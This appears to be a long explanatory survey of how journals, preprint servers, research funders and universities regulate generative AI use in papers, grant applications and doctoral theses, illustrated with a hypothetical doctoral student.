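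Some editors also find disclosure inadequate. In *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing*, Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues (2026), writing as editors of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, accept that it is important for transparency but say it fails to address more basic concerns about scholarly communication, ownership of ideas and scientific integrity. This seems right about understanding, since Ruiz could truthfully report the model, the version and every prompt and still be unable to explain her own literature review.

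### Which uses are exempt

Elsevier and JAMA Network both exempt grammar and spelling checks from disclosure. Elsevier also exempts the basic functions of reference managers, and specialist assistive technology that disabled authors use solely for accessibility. Authors must disclose a tool when it substantively changes sentence structure or the organisation of a passage.

AJPS has no such exemption. Its authors must disclose any AI tool they use, and Reiter and Berinsky include copyediting and proofreading among the uses to report. The American Physical Society likewise requires disclosure whenever authors use AI. For the American Astronomical Society's journals, *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* requires disclosure whenever a language model helped to prepare the manuscript, and suggests that authors may also want to tell the editor and referee which sections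 benefited. arXiv asks authors to report only significant use, following the standards of their subject.

An exemption for grammar correction is harder to apply than to state. If Ruiz asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a paragraph, it may also merge two sentences and move a clause to the front. That is probably a substantive change by Elsevier's standard, but Ruiz asked only for an exempt one and may not compare the versions. Requiring authors to report all AI use avoids this problem, but nearly every paper would then carry a disclosure, and readers would soon skip them.

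Disclosure rules also affect authors unequally. Elsevier does not require a native English speaker to declare using a chatbot to tidy punctuation, but an author who writes in Spanish and uses one to translate the text must declare it, and should have someone who knows both languages and the science check the translation. Goldberg and colleagues regard translation as especially valuable for scientists who write in a second language. RheumNow reports that some authors avoid disclosure because they fear biased reviews, so those who need the most help with English presumably have the most reason not to disclose it.

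### Which uses are forbidden

Journals apply their strictest rules to evidence. Elsevier lets authors use AI to make a flow chart of an experiment if they disclose it in the caption. They may use it to plot a graph only if the graph follows directly from the data by a reproducible method. They may not use it to create or alter microscope images, X-ray scans or other primary observations, and they must use established image software even to adjust brightness and contrast. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains on Elsevier's behalf that a conceptual diagram differs from an image that represents research evidence. JAMA Network bans clinical images that AI has created or manipulated, unless the AI was part of the disclosed research method.

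JAMA Network also forbids authors to use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments. According to RheumNow, editors had seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people without expertise in the topic. Authors may not use AI to generate or even format references either, because editors kept receiving plausible citations to papers that do not exist. JAMA Network recommends ordinary reference managers instead, but Elsevier warns its own authors that EndNote, Mendeley and others now include generative AI options.

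The JAMA Network also bars authors from using AI to help write their replies to reviewers and editors. Reviewers often have little else by which to judge whether the authors understand their paper, so the rule protects valuable evidence, but a well-edited AI reply would be very hard to recognise.

AJPS asks authors to avoid using AI to draft the manuscript or substantial elements of it, such as the literature review, the theoretical framework or the interpretation of results. But Reiter and Berinsky list "drafting or revising individual passages" among the uses that authors should disclose. Authors are therefore expected to disclose an AI-drafted paragraph and avoid an AI-drafted literature review, with no stated point at which several paragraphs become a review. The American Physical Society, by contrast, widened its permitted uses in June (on the 17th, according to Academic Jobs) to include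 literature synthesis, data analysis and scientific reasoning.

*Generating the New World* (2026), a critical post by Akira Kato on EJIL's blog, EJIL: Talk!, describes the journal's rule on AI contributions. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh the AI's. A paper fails if the AI's contribution would have earned a human co-authorship. Editors interpret these requirements according to legal academics' best practice on authorship and responsibility.

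Kato objects first that legal scholars do not agree on when a human research assistant deserves co-authorship, so the practice that the test relies on is unclear. Kato argues that even collecting the relevant literature involves judging what is relevant, and that someone outside the research is badly placed to decide how much that was worth. Second, Kato finds the analogy between an AI system and a human assistant fragile, and points out that the policy itself reserves the word "intellectual" for the human side. Kato also fears that unclear limits, combined with compulsory disclosure and the possibility of severe sanctions, will spread from a prominent journal to others and hold back a necessary change in how scholars work.

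Niccolò Ridi is more favourable, calling the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow" in a post listed under *Artificial Intelligence* on EJIL: Talk!. The editors explained the policy when they introduced it, but do not appear to have answered Kato in public. Kato's first objection seems the stronger one. The result of the test also depends heavily on the field. Under the ICMJE criteria, a human who only wrote up somebody else's analysis would not be an author, so using an AI to do the same would pass. In law, where the argument and its wording are hard to separate, it would probably fail. The Goettingen Journal of International Law has a simpler rule. Its *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) allows AI for language editing, citation management and outlining, but bars it from drafting any part of the substantive content.

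### Journals that refuse all AI writing

In October 2026 several Chinese journals stopped accepting manuscripts that AI had helped to write, even if it had only polished them. 钟 (2026) collected their statements in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*. *Wutai Mountain Research* announced on 15 October that it would refuse any paper generated, rewritten, polished or translated with AI. Its editors had found signs of AI in some submissions, including empty content, padding, broken logic and repetition. Some also contained altered quotations and invented sources and historical facts, which are especially damaging in a humanities journal.

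Three journals of Shenyang Normal University, covering social science, education and natural science, announced a similar refusal "for now". They said that more and more authors were submitting AI-assisted work without disclosing it, and that this was harming reviewers' judgement. They appear to have concluded that if authors would not disclose, it was simpler to refuse all AI-assisted work.

*Youth Journal*'s editors also gave a reason of principle. They hold that a view cannot be separated from the words that express it, so an article that AI helped to write cannot fully show the originality of its author's thinking. Deirdre McCloskey similarly argues that content and expression are inseparable. This reasoning would make even polishing with AI objectionable. The editors also reported padded prose, gaps in logic and fabricated content, and invited authors to submit "handmade" manuscripts.

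In the same statement, *Youth Journal* acknowledges that methods for detecting AI text are imperfect. It says that despite several safeguards, it still cannot fully determine whether AI contributed to a manuscript, including articles it has already published, and it holds authors responsible for any resulting problems. The ban therefore relies on authors' honesty. Honest authors who used a chatbot to polish a paragraph will submit elsewhere, while dishonest ones who edit carefully will probably go undetected. The ban may still reduce careless work, since the crudest AI text is the easiest to spot.

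These journals are not typical even in China. 岳 reported that in July and August *Consumer Economics*, *Vocational and Technical Education* and the *Journal of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics* had reserved the core of a paper for its human authors. *Consumer Economics* allowed AI for literature searches, proofreading, formatting and language polishing if authors disclosed the tool and the extent of its use. Outside China, the American Philosophical Society's APS Press also refuses to publish work whose arguments or style have been affected by generative AI.

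### One manuscript under five sets of rules

Suppose Ruiz finished her paper on coated steel with help from a chatbot, and all these journals considered papers about rust. The table gives the most natural reading of each policy for five things the chatbot might have done.

| What the chatbot did | Elsevier | JAMA Network | AJPS | American Physical Society | *Wutai Mountain Research* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
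| Corrected spelling and grammar | Exempt | Exempt | Disclose | Disclose | Refused |
| Reorganised her discussion section | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Refused |
| Translated a page she wrote in Spanish | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Refused |
| Drafted the literature review | Disclose, if she made a genuine intellectual contribution | Disclose | Avoid | Disclose | Refused |
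| Formatted the reference list | Disclose | Forbidden | Disclose | Disclose | Unclear |

The rules in the table treat grammar correction in three different ways. The oddest result concerns reference lists. Formatting references seems the most harmless task in the table after spelling, yet it is the only one JAMA Network forbids outright. The ban makes sense as a precaution, because a system that reformats eighty references can alter or invent one. If Ruiz turned her paper into a letter to the editor, JAMA Network would also ban AI drafting instead of requiring disclosure.

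Elsevier considers it inappropriate to generate a section without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author. Ruiz has probably met that standard for her literature review if she chose the papers, read them, and rewrote the chatbot's account of their disagreements, but not if she only skimmed the draft and changed a few adjectives. An editor could not tell from the manuscript which she had done, and her declaration could be the same in either case.

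### What follows a breach

The AJPS policy states no penalty. Elsevier warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. The American Academy of Family Physicians will reject any manuscript that contains them, according to its *AI Best Practices*. *Wutai Mountain Research* rejects manuscripts that break its rule and may restrict or refuse the author's later submissions. For medical journals in general, the ICMJE mentions corrective action and, in some circumstances, misconduct.

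These policies repeatedly mention fabricated references because an editor can check whether a cited paper exists but not whether an author disclosed all use of AI. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that JAMA Network's rules also start from the principle that authors are responsible for the accuracy of their content, however they produced it. Penalties for invented references enforce that principle directly, without requiring anyone to prove that AI was involved.

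arXiv has the most specific penalty. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, had announced one-year bans for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) the details. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist, or a comment left behind by the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can complain about papers that get past it. Particle.news, a news aggregator, adds that a moderator must document the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

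After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may require them to submit only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers. The penalty can therefore last much longer than a year for someone who publishes slowly.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to the paper. If Ruiz submits a paper with invented references, Petrov and her supervisor, Hale, could be suspended too, which gives them a good reason to check the reference list. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration and flag the person who posted the paper. Sigurðsson describes cases in which unaffiliated people added a whole collaboration to a paper without telling it.

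This penalty is deliberately narrow. It catches authors who did not read their own submission, but an author who removes the chatbot's comments and checks the references will avoid it even if AI drafted every sentence. That is a reasonable start, because arXiv permits AI as a tool and objects when authors don't check the results. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a critic, Richardson, who shares the aim but doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the ban on so many papers. Sigurðsson concedes that screening tools take work to test and soon become outdated as AI systems and their users change.

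### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv also began to limit the number of papers it would consider. Its computer science section had already started turning away review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. As The Decoder reported, such papers had never been an official content type, and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, took a different emergency measure in November 2025 and stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write an AI policy, which SocArXiv released in March.

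Since 1 October 2026, no one may submit more than two new papers to arXiv in a calendar month, whatever the subject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) links the decision to a rise in submissions, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than that. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice should be.

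Authors may also have only three submissions in progress at a time, a limit that dates from 2024. 闻 (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that a rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two places. This probably matters more than the number of places, because submitting a paper with little substance used to take almost no effort once AI had drafted it, and now it uses a place that a better paper could have had. The same rule discourages authors from slicing one study into several "salami" papers, a practice 闻 lists among arXiv's complaints.

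arXiv's cap of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026), who writes the astronomy blog In the Dark, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. It also ignores quality. Avasthi (2026), who discloses that Claude organised the post from a rant, complains that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, even though researchers with AI agents can move from question to result in days. The criticism is partly fair for very productive groups. But the cap still allows 24 papers a year, more than most researchers could claim to have checked closely, and arXiv relies on submitters to do that checking.

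## The rules of research funders

A journal that doubts a paper can ask for its data, but a research funder has much less to ask for, because a grant application mostly describes work that nobody has done yet. Suppose Hale, Ruiz's supervisor, applies for three years of money to test the polymer coating on offshore pipes. The application contains a hypothesis, a work plan, a budget and perhaps the first results from Ruiz's steel plates. Reviewers can check those results, but they must judge the rest by whether the plan makes sense and whether Hale seems able to carry it out. As with a thesis chapter, a careful plan is weaker evidence on both points now that an AI system can draft one in an afternoon and write ten more for other funders.

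### What applicants may do

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has one of the strictest rules. NIH (2025) announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline it would not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI had "substantially developed" it or any section of it. *Apply Responsibly* (NIH, 2025) adds that NIH will not consider such an application. Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative work. Neither text defines "substantially", so Hale would have to guess whether NIH would accept a work plan that AI drafted and Hale half rewrote.

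The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks for much less. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to state in the project description whether and how they used generative AI, and holds them responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of what they submit. A footnote extends the policy to any content the applicant did not develop, which seems to include text written by a hired grant writer as well as by a chatbot. University of Colorado Boulder's current advice to researchers, *AI Usage in Proposals*, still describes disclosure as voluntary.

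For awards made from 8 December 2025, NSF's new definition of research misconduct expressly includes misconduct that a person commits with the help of other people or tools, including AI, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. An applicant therefore cannot blame plagiarism on the chatbot that copied the passage. The new wording does not make AI drafting misconduct in itself.

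UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, forbids applicants from generating an application or a section of one "without human involvement". Almost any human editing would seem to satisfy that wording. In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI expects applicants to be open about substantive uses, such as developing hypotheses or generating an abstract, and exempts minimal ones. It counts translation into English as minimal, whereas Elsevier requires authors to declare it.

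UKRI also promises that a declaration will not affect the assessment, and tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This should reassure applicants who write in a second language and fear biased reviews. But the people who read an application most closely cannot raise a suspicion in their reports.

UKRI's policy builds on a joint statement that British funders first published in September 2023. The June 2026 version, given in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, adds examples of acceptable and unacceptable use and a passage on how funders themselves use AI. Wellcome, a medical research charity, goes further than the joint statement in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, which makes declaration compulsory, with some exceptions.

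The Australian Research Council (ARC) updated its policy on 28 April 2026. Applicants may still use AI as a support tool, but remain responsible for the authorship and intellectual content of the application. Academic Jobs reports that the ARC and Australia's medical research council encourage disclosure but don't require a statement in every application. The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, are not binding. Under them, researchers remain responsible for what they produce with AI and should report substantial use.

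### What assessors may do

Funders restrict AI use more uniformly for assessors than for applicants, mainly because applications are confidential. NIH banned generative AI from peer review in June 2023, according to a letter from the University of Rochester to its researchers. In December 2023, NSF forbade reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to a tool it has not approved, because it considers text entered into such a tool to have entered the public domain. UKRI lets assessors use AI to polish the language of their own reviews, provided that they enter no part of the application. Australian reviewers may use AI for grammar and clarity but not to evaluate proposals, according to Academic Jobs. The Commission's guidelines similarly advise researchers not to use AI substantially in evaluating proposals.

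Confidentiality is a weaker objection when a funder runs its own secure system. The British joint statement allows funders to process applications with AI tools that protect the data, though it rules out using generative AI to make funding decisions. UKRI has a second reason for its restriction, which a secure system would not remove. It chooses assessors for their expertise and wants their own judgement.

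### Finding a breach and acting on it

NIH says it will keep using the latest technology to detect AI-generated text, but does not name a tool or give an error rate in its notice. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, call bans of this kind "impossible to enforce", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

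Expert readers would be a poor substitute for software in detecting AI-written applications. In a blind test described in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts judged whether short, anonymous research proposals came from people or from AI. They recognised 79% of the AI-written proposals but mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. If a funder received 1,000 applications, 200 of them written by AI, and its reviewers did as well as these experts, they would flag 158 of the AI-written applications and 224 of the others. Most of the flagged applicants would therefore have been wrongly flagged.

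Two AI reviewers in the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified whether each proposal was written by AI or a person. That is encouraging for NIH's approach, but the test compared AI-written proposals with lightly corrected human ones. Real applications often mix AI and human writing, and NIH would have to decide how much AI-written text in a section is too much.

Funders can withdraw money after accepting an application, a power that journals lack. If NIH detects AI use after an award, it may disallow costs, suspend or terminate the grant, and withhold future awards. It may also refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity at the same time. That office would probably need more than AI drafting to find misconduct, but NIH's own sanctions do not appear to depend on such a finding. Hale could therefore lose a grant because AI drafted the work plan, even if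 the research was going well.

UKRI acts only after an investigation has upheld at least part of an allegation of research misconduct. It can then remove the researcher from the project, terminate the funding, reclaim unspent money from the institution that holds the grant, and bar the researcher from applying again, even indefinitely. Because the institution can lose money, it has a reason to check what its staff submit. From October 2026 UKRI is also using in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. Applicants may not use AI during interviews. Like a viva, an interview can test whether Hale understands the plan, though interviewing everyone would be expensive.

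### How fast applications are growing

For many funders, the volume of applications is a more urgent problem than any single AI-drafted one. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of roughly a third in the last year. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

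Rees and Wilsdon think that AI played a significant part, but say they cannot yet determine how much. There are certainly other causes. Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency*, a digest of a report in *Nature*, says that applications from the United States to the European Research Council (ERC) rose by 120% in its latest round, against 17% overall, after the Trump administration cut thousands of grants. At UKRI, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. An application's chance of success there is now less than 30% of what it was seven years ago. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, and the fall in the number of grants has nothing to do with whether applicants use AI.

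Applications, or at least their texts, have also improved. Times Higher Education reports that 5% fell below the threshold for further consideration in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report a similar fall in the share of proposals scoring below 70%. They argue that AI has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance, so choosing among so many excellent-looking proposals already resembles a lottery, and that funders should consider holding actual lotteries.

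### Caps on applications

NIH responded by accepting no more than six new, renewal, resubmission or revision applications a year from any principal investigator, the person who leads a project, including those who lead one jointly. Training and conference grants are exempt. NIH's notice cites evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Evermann's *NOT-OD-25-132*, written for researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, explains that an application counts toward the cap once it has passed an administrative check, even if it is withdrawn after peer review. Ohio State University's *NIH policy update* explains that submissions before 25 September 2025 did not count, which makes 2026 the first full year under the cap.

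NIH's cap of six applications per person a year probably has little effect on the total. NIH says that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If 13 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants submitted ten applications each and the other 987 averaged one and a half, the group would submit about 1,610, and the cap would remove 52 of them, or 3%. The cap would do nothing if thousands of researchers each went from one application to two, which seems the most likely kind of growth from faster drafting. No comparison of NIH's totals before and after the cap appears to be public yet, so this remains a prediction.

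The cap makes more sense as a safeguard against extreme cases. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees says that with AI agents the marginal cost of producing an application "falls to zero". Under a cap, each application still uses up part of a limited allowance, as each preprint does under arXiv's monthly limit. The lotteries that Bulla and Mikula favour would badly need a cap. If every eligible application had a 10% chance, an investigator with six would have a 47% chance of winning at least one grant, and an investigator with 40 would have more than 98%.

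NIH has separately proposed limiting how many research project grants one investigator can hold at once, which it discusses in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). The cap would spread awards among more people, but it would not directly limit how many applications reviewers must read.

On 16 April 2026 the ERC (2026) announced longer restrictions on applicants who had been unsuccessful in the last two rounds, because a sharp rise in applications was straining reviewers and staff. Researchers objected, and by 29 April the ERC (2026) had withdrawn much of the change. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reports that individual grants returned to the previous years' rules, while some restrictions on applicants with low recent scores remained for Synergy grants, which fund teams. The 2027 programme does limit each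 applicant to one proposal, with a second allowed if the ERC declares the first ineligible, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*.

A ban after a low score discourages careless applications more strongly than NIH's cap does, because a weak proposal limits the applicant's future chances to apply. But it also penalizes researchers whose good ideas failed to convince the panel, which may explain the protests.

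Rees and Wilsdon would have funders rely less on the written proposal and more on the applicant's team and past research, using AI to compare the applicant's record with the claims in the application. A record of finished work is harder to generate than a plan, but relying on it favours people who already have one. Ruiz, applying for a first grant after the doctorate, would have one paper and sixty steel plates to show. Rees and Wilsdon also warn against concentrating money on those who have already succeeded.

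### What AI reviewers reward

The growth in applications tempts funders to let AI do some of the reviewing. In *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty* (2026), Diogo Machado tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 139 Austrian grant proposals. According to Liu and colleagues, who cite the study in their paper on authors and reviewers, humans were more likely to select proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not.

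Machado calls the study a "small-sample evaluation" in its subtitle, and a modest preference for novelty could go unnoticed in 139 proposals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The result is a good reason for funders to test current systems for the same weakness, but it does not show that those systems share it.

Human reviewers may not reward novelty reliably either. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards at NSF and NIH between 2021 and 2025, which found that texts with more AI involvement were less distinct from other recent work. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that greater AI involvement went with better odds of funding at NIH, but not at NSF. Yifan Qian, one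 of the researchers, said the team could only speculate about the reason. For example, laboratories that were already successful might have adopted AI sooner. Some of the lost distinctiveness could also come from wording, since AI tends to phrase different ideas alike. Still, if NIH's reviewers had been favouring more generic proposals, that would fit badly with the reason for NIH's ban, which was to protect original ideas.

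Evidence from an Indian programme showed that automated screening risks excluding promising proposals before any expert reads them. Technopolis Group, a research policy consultancy, notes that AI tends to agree with human reviewers about clearly strong and clearly weak proposals but struggles to rank those in between, where competitive calls are decided. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted AI screening of biomedical proposals with people checking the rejections.

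UKRI is starting with a retrospective trial, which compares AI assessments of past applications with the panels' decisions. It has also agreed to give researchers access to data on up to 2,000 proposals, Chemistry World reports. A retrospective trial puts no applicant at risk, but it treats the old decisions as the standard, so an AI system that reproduced a panel's caution would score well. UKRI would also need to look at what the funded projects found, but it has no such results for the projects it turned down.

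## University rules on AI in doctoral theses

A university supervises every doctoral candidate for years and usually questions each one before awarding the degree, so it has far more chances to notice how someone uses AI than a journal does, or a funder that can interview a few applicants. Universities' rules differ widely. Some require a signed declaration, some ban AI-written prose, some leave the matter to the examiners' questions, and others run each thesis through an AI-text detector and set a maximum score. Many combine these methods. The University at Buffalo, in New York State, told every graduate programme to write its own thesis policy by fall 2026, so its rules can differ between departments.

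### Declarations

The University of Auckland's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Doctoral Research Guidelines*, in force since 1 September 2026, apply long before the thesis is written. Candidates should discuss AI with their supervisors before using it. The supervisors must explicitly approve each intended use, and minutes or an email must record the agreement. The candidate then describes the agreed use in the full thesis proposal. A committee considers the proposal at the confirmation review, where it decides whether the candidate may continue.

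The University of Auckland's *Candidate Declaration on GenAI Use* (2026) gives the wording that candidates must include with that proposal and again with the finished thesis. They choose between two statements. In the first, they declare that they have not used generative AI in their research or thesis, apart from improving spelling, punctuation and grammar. In the second, they declare that they have used it only under conditions their supervisor approved. They also confirm that they have:

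- recorded the tools and versions, where reasonable;
- recorded what the AI did, what they gave it and how they checked the results, again where reasonable;
- identified any text, images or tables that AI created or substantively modified;
- accepted full responsibility for AI-assisted content, and prepared to defend all aspects of the work.

Ruiz could fill in Elsevier's declaration on the day she submitted a paper, but she could not honestly sign Auckland's second statement unless she had talked to Hale, her supervisor, much earlier. If she had a chatbot restructure a chapter in her second year without asking anyone, neither of Auckland's statements would be true, and she would have to confess or lie. Auckland does tell supervisors with concerns to start by guiding the candidate towards appropriate use, which should make confessing easier.

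Since September 2025, every research thesis at Dublin City University (DCU) must list the generative AI tools the candidate used and the purpose of each. DCU's *Guidance for Postgraduate Research Students and Supervisors on Declaring and Reporting Use* (2025) suggests keeping a log under five headings: tools, outputs, prompts, iterations (how many rounds, and of what kind) and critical reflection. In its example, a student had Google's Gemini summarise articles to sort them into high, medium and low priority for reading. Candidates whose research is about language models need not list every prompt.

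DCU told students already well into their doctorates to reconstruct their past AI use as best they could, so some early lists will rely on memory. Students who used no AI must certify this, and the wording has no exception for grammar checks, so a student who had Gemini check a page of punctuation apparently can't sign the certification.

A declaration mainly addresses whether the candidate did or directed the work, and it is only the candidate's word. Auckland relies on the confirmation committee and the examiners to test whether the candidate understands the work. It warns that candidates whose AI use kept them from engaging deeply with their research may be unable to answer questions about it.

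### Bans on AI prose

Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, forbids candidates to use AI to write the thesis. Its *Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Postgraduate Research* allows them to use AI to proofread their own text, suggest section headings for it, explain error messages in code, and draft interview questions that they then refine. They may not use it to draft paragraphs, rewrite their prose, change its tone or paraphrase sources, and they may not cite a paper they know only from an AI summary. They should prefer ordinary tools, such as library databases, where these exist.

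At submission the candidate signs a statement that any AI use stayed within these limits. A breach can end the candidate's registration.

The ban is meant to ensure that doctoral candidates know what is in their chapters because they wrote them. Like the Chinese journals' bans, it relies on the writer's honesty.

Royal Holloway makes an exception for translation. A candidate may write a chapter in Spanish and have an approved AI tool translate it, provided they check the result, for instance by translating it back with another tool. But they may not ask the same tool to improve clumsy English they wrote themselves. In both cases the tool would write most of the final English. The rule makes sense if candidates only need to have worked out the argument in some language, but then it's hard to see why having AI rewrite their English is worse.

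Other British universities set different limits. The University of Birmingham's *Guidance on the use of GenAI for thesis writing* treats AI as a third-party editor, much like a human proofreader. AI may correct grammar and shorten long sentences, but candidates are to work its suggestions into their own sentences instead of pasting them in. They must not use it to translate large amounts of text into English or to rewrite computer code. In the acknowledgements, they are to name the tool, describe the editing it was allowed to do and confirm that it did nothing more. The University of Westminster's *Guidance for Doctoral Researchers on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts asking a system to rephrase a draft "in proper English" as academic misconduct.

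### Disclosure on the journal model

The University of Copenhagen's *Can I use Artificial Intelligence (AI)-assisted technologies in my thesis*, which the university's leadership approved on 5 January 2026, relies on the Vancouver guidelines for medical journals, also called the ICMJE's *Recommendations*. Candidates must clearly disclose and describe their AI use, and are solely responsible for the thesis. The university does not want meticulous detail, and suggests the way scientific articles acknowledge human help as a model.

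Copenhagen does not ban generated text or require a supervisor's approval, but it advises candidates to check every fact and use nothing they cannot check. It also warns that AI is likely to edit a complete text well but much less likely to write a truthful one from a short prompt. Programs that detect patterns in images or data count as analytical software, and candidates describe them as they would a statistics package.

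This is easy to follow, and examiners will probably read a short acknowledgement more carefully than an appendix of prompts. But disclosing that a chatbot drafted a literature review does not show that the candidate understands the review, which matters more in a thesis than in a journal article. Copenhagen's second requirement might help. Candidates must show that they have mastered their methods and can communicate their research, and their use of AI must not compromise that. The university leaves the assessors to decide whether it has.

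### Questions at the oral defence

In Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, *Generative AI Use for PGR Summative Assessment* invites examiners, and the assessors at two earlier reviews, to discuss AI use with the candidate. Candidates should be able to give a detailed and reflective account of their use, "or lack of use". Because this includes candidates who did not use AI, an examiner can raise the subject with everyone without implying suspicion. Examiners should also test whether the candidate understands the work at a deep technical level, which a signed declaration cannot show.

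The division has also required a written statement since Trinity Term 2026, Oxford's summer term. It goes straight after the abstract and gives the tool, its version, the company behind it and what the candidate used it for. Candidates must declare AI-written code, but need not declare using AI for debugging, small local corrections, background research, translation or help with bibliographies. They may not submit chapters or parts of chapters that AI wrote, even in close paraphrase.

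Because of the exemptions, Ruiz could leave two years of AI literature searches out of her statement and still have to describe them in the viva if asked. The wording only invites examiners to ask about AI use, so one who spends two hours on corrosion chemistry and never mentions AI has presumably broken no rule.

Oxford also bars plots that AI makes directly from a prompt. Candidates may use AI to refine existing plotting code, but they must always give that code to the examiners. This is one of the few rules in these policies that helps examiners check whether the work was done as reported, because they can run the code on Ruiz's data and see whether it produces the same graph.

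Only universities that hold oral defences can use this method, and some have only recently begun to require them. In South Africa, the University of Johannesburg's Senate approved a compulsory oral on 16 November 2022, according to the university's *Guidelines for implementation of the compulsory oral defence for doctoral students* (2023). ChatGPT was released two weeks later, so, as at Adelaide, chatbots cannot have been the reason. The Faculty of Science at the University of the Witwatersrand requires an oral of doctoral students registered from 2025, and the University of Cape Town requires one of everyone who applies from 2026.

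These dates leave a gap of several years. A Witwatersrand science student who registered in 2024 has had capable chatbots for the whole doctorate but falls outside the new requirement. The first students covered by it will mostly submit in 2028 or later. Students outside the requirement may never face such questioning, though how well it exposes AI drafting is an empirical question.

### Percentage limits

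Chinese law treats ghostwriting a degree thesis as misconduct that justifies withholding or revoking the degree. In the legal article *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, Wang (2026) reports that universities generally regard AI ghostwriting the same way and rely mainly on detection results from outside companies to establish it.

Under a notice dated October 2025, the graduate school of Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics has tested every master's and doctoral thesis since 1 January 2026 before sending it to outside reviewers. The test estimates how much of the text matches existing sources and how much AI generated. The estimated AI share may not exceed 15% for a doctoral thesis, 20% for a full-time master's thesis or 25% for a part-time one. If a thesis exceeds its limit, the candidate revises it by a deadline, the supervisor agrees to the new version, the candidate's school reviews it,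 and the graduate school tests it again. Only a thesis that passes can go on to review and defence. Whatever the score, candidates must themselves produce the central claims, main data, analysis, experimental design and conclusions.

Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics published the first results in *2026年上半年研究生学位论文评查情况通报* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it tested 1,048 theses, 11 of them doctoral, with a detector from CNKI, China's main academic database. Of these, 23 exceeded the AI limit, and all 23 passed after revision. The candidates may have worked out the flagged passages for themselves, or they may equally have reworded sentences until the score fell. The retest cannot show which, because the detector measures the wording both times.

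Limits for undergraduate theses vary more. Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?* (2026) reports that Sichuan University allows 20% in the humanities and 15% in science, engineering and medicine, while three other universities allow 40%. A thesis that scores 30% could go to its defence at those three but not at Sichuan. Huanqiu also quotes a Beijing student who likes to set out his ideas in everyday speech and have a model turn them into academic prose, which he finds gives a high AI score. The ideas in such a thesis are the student's own, whereas a student who retyped a chatbot's ideas in their own words would probably score much lower.

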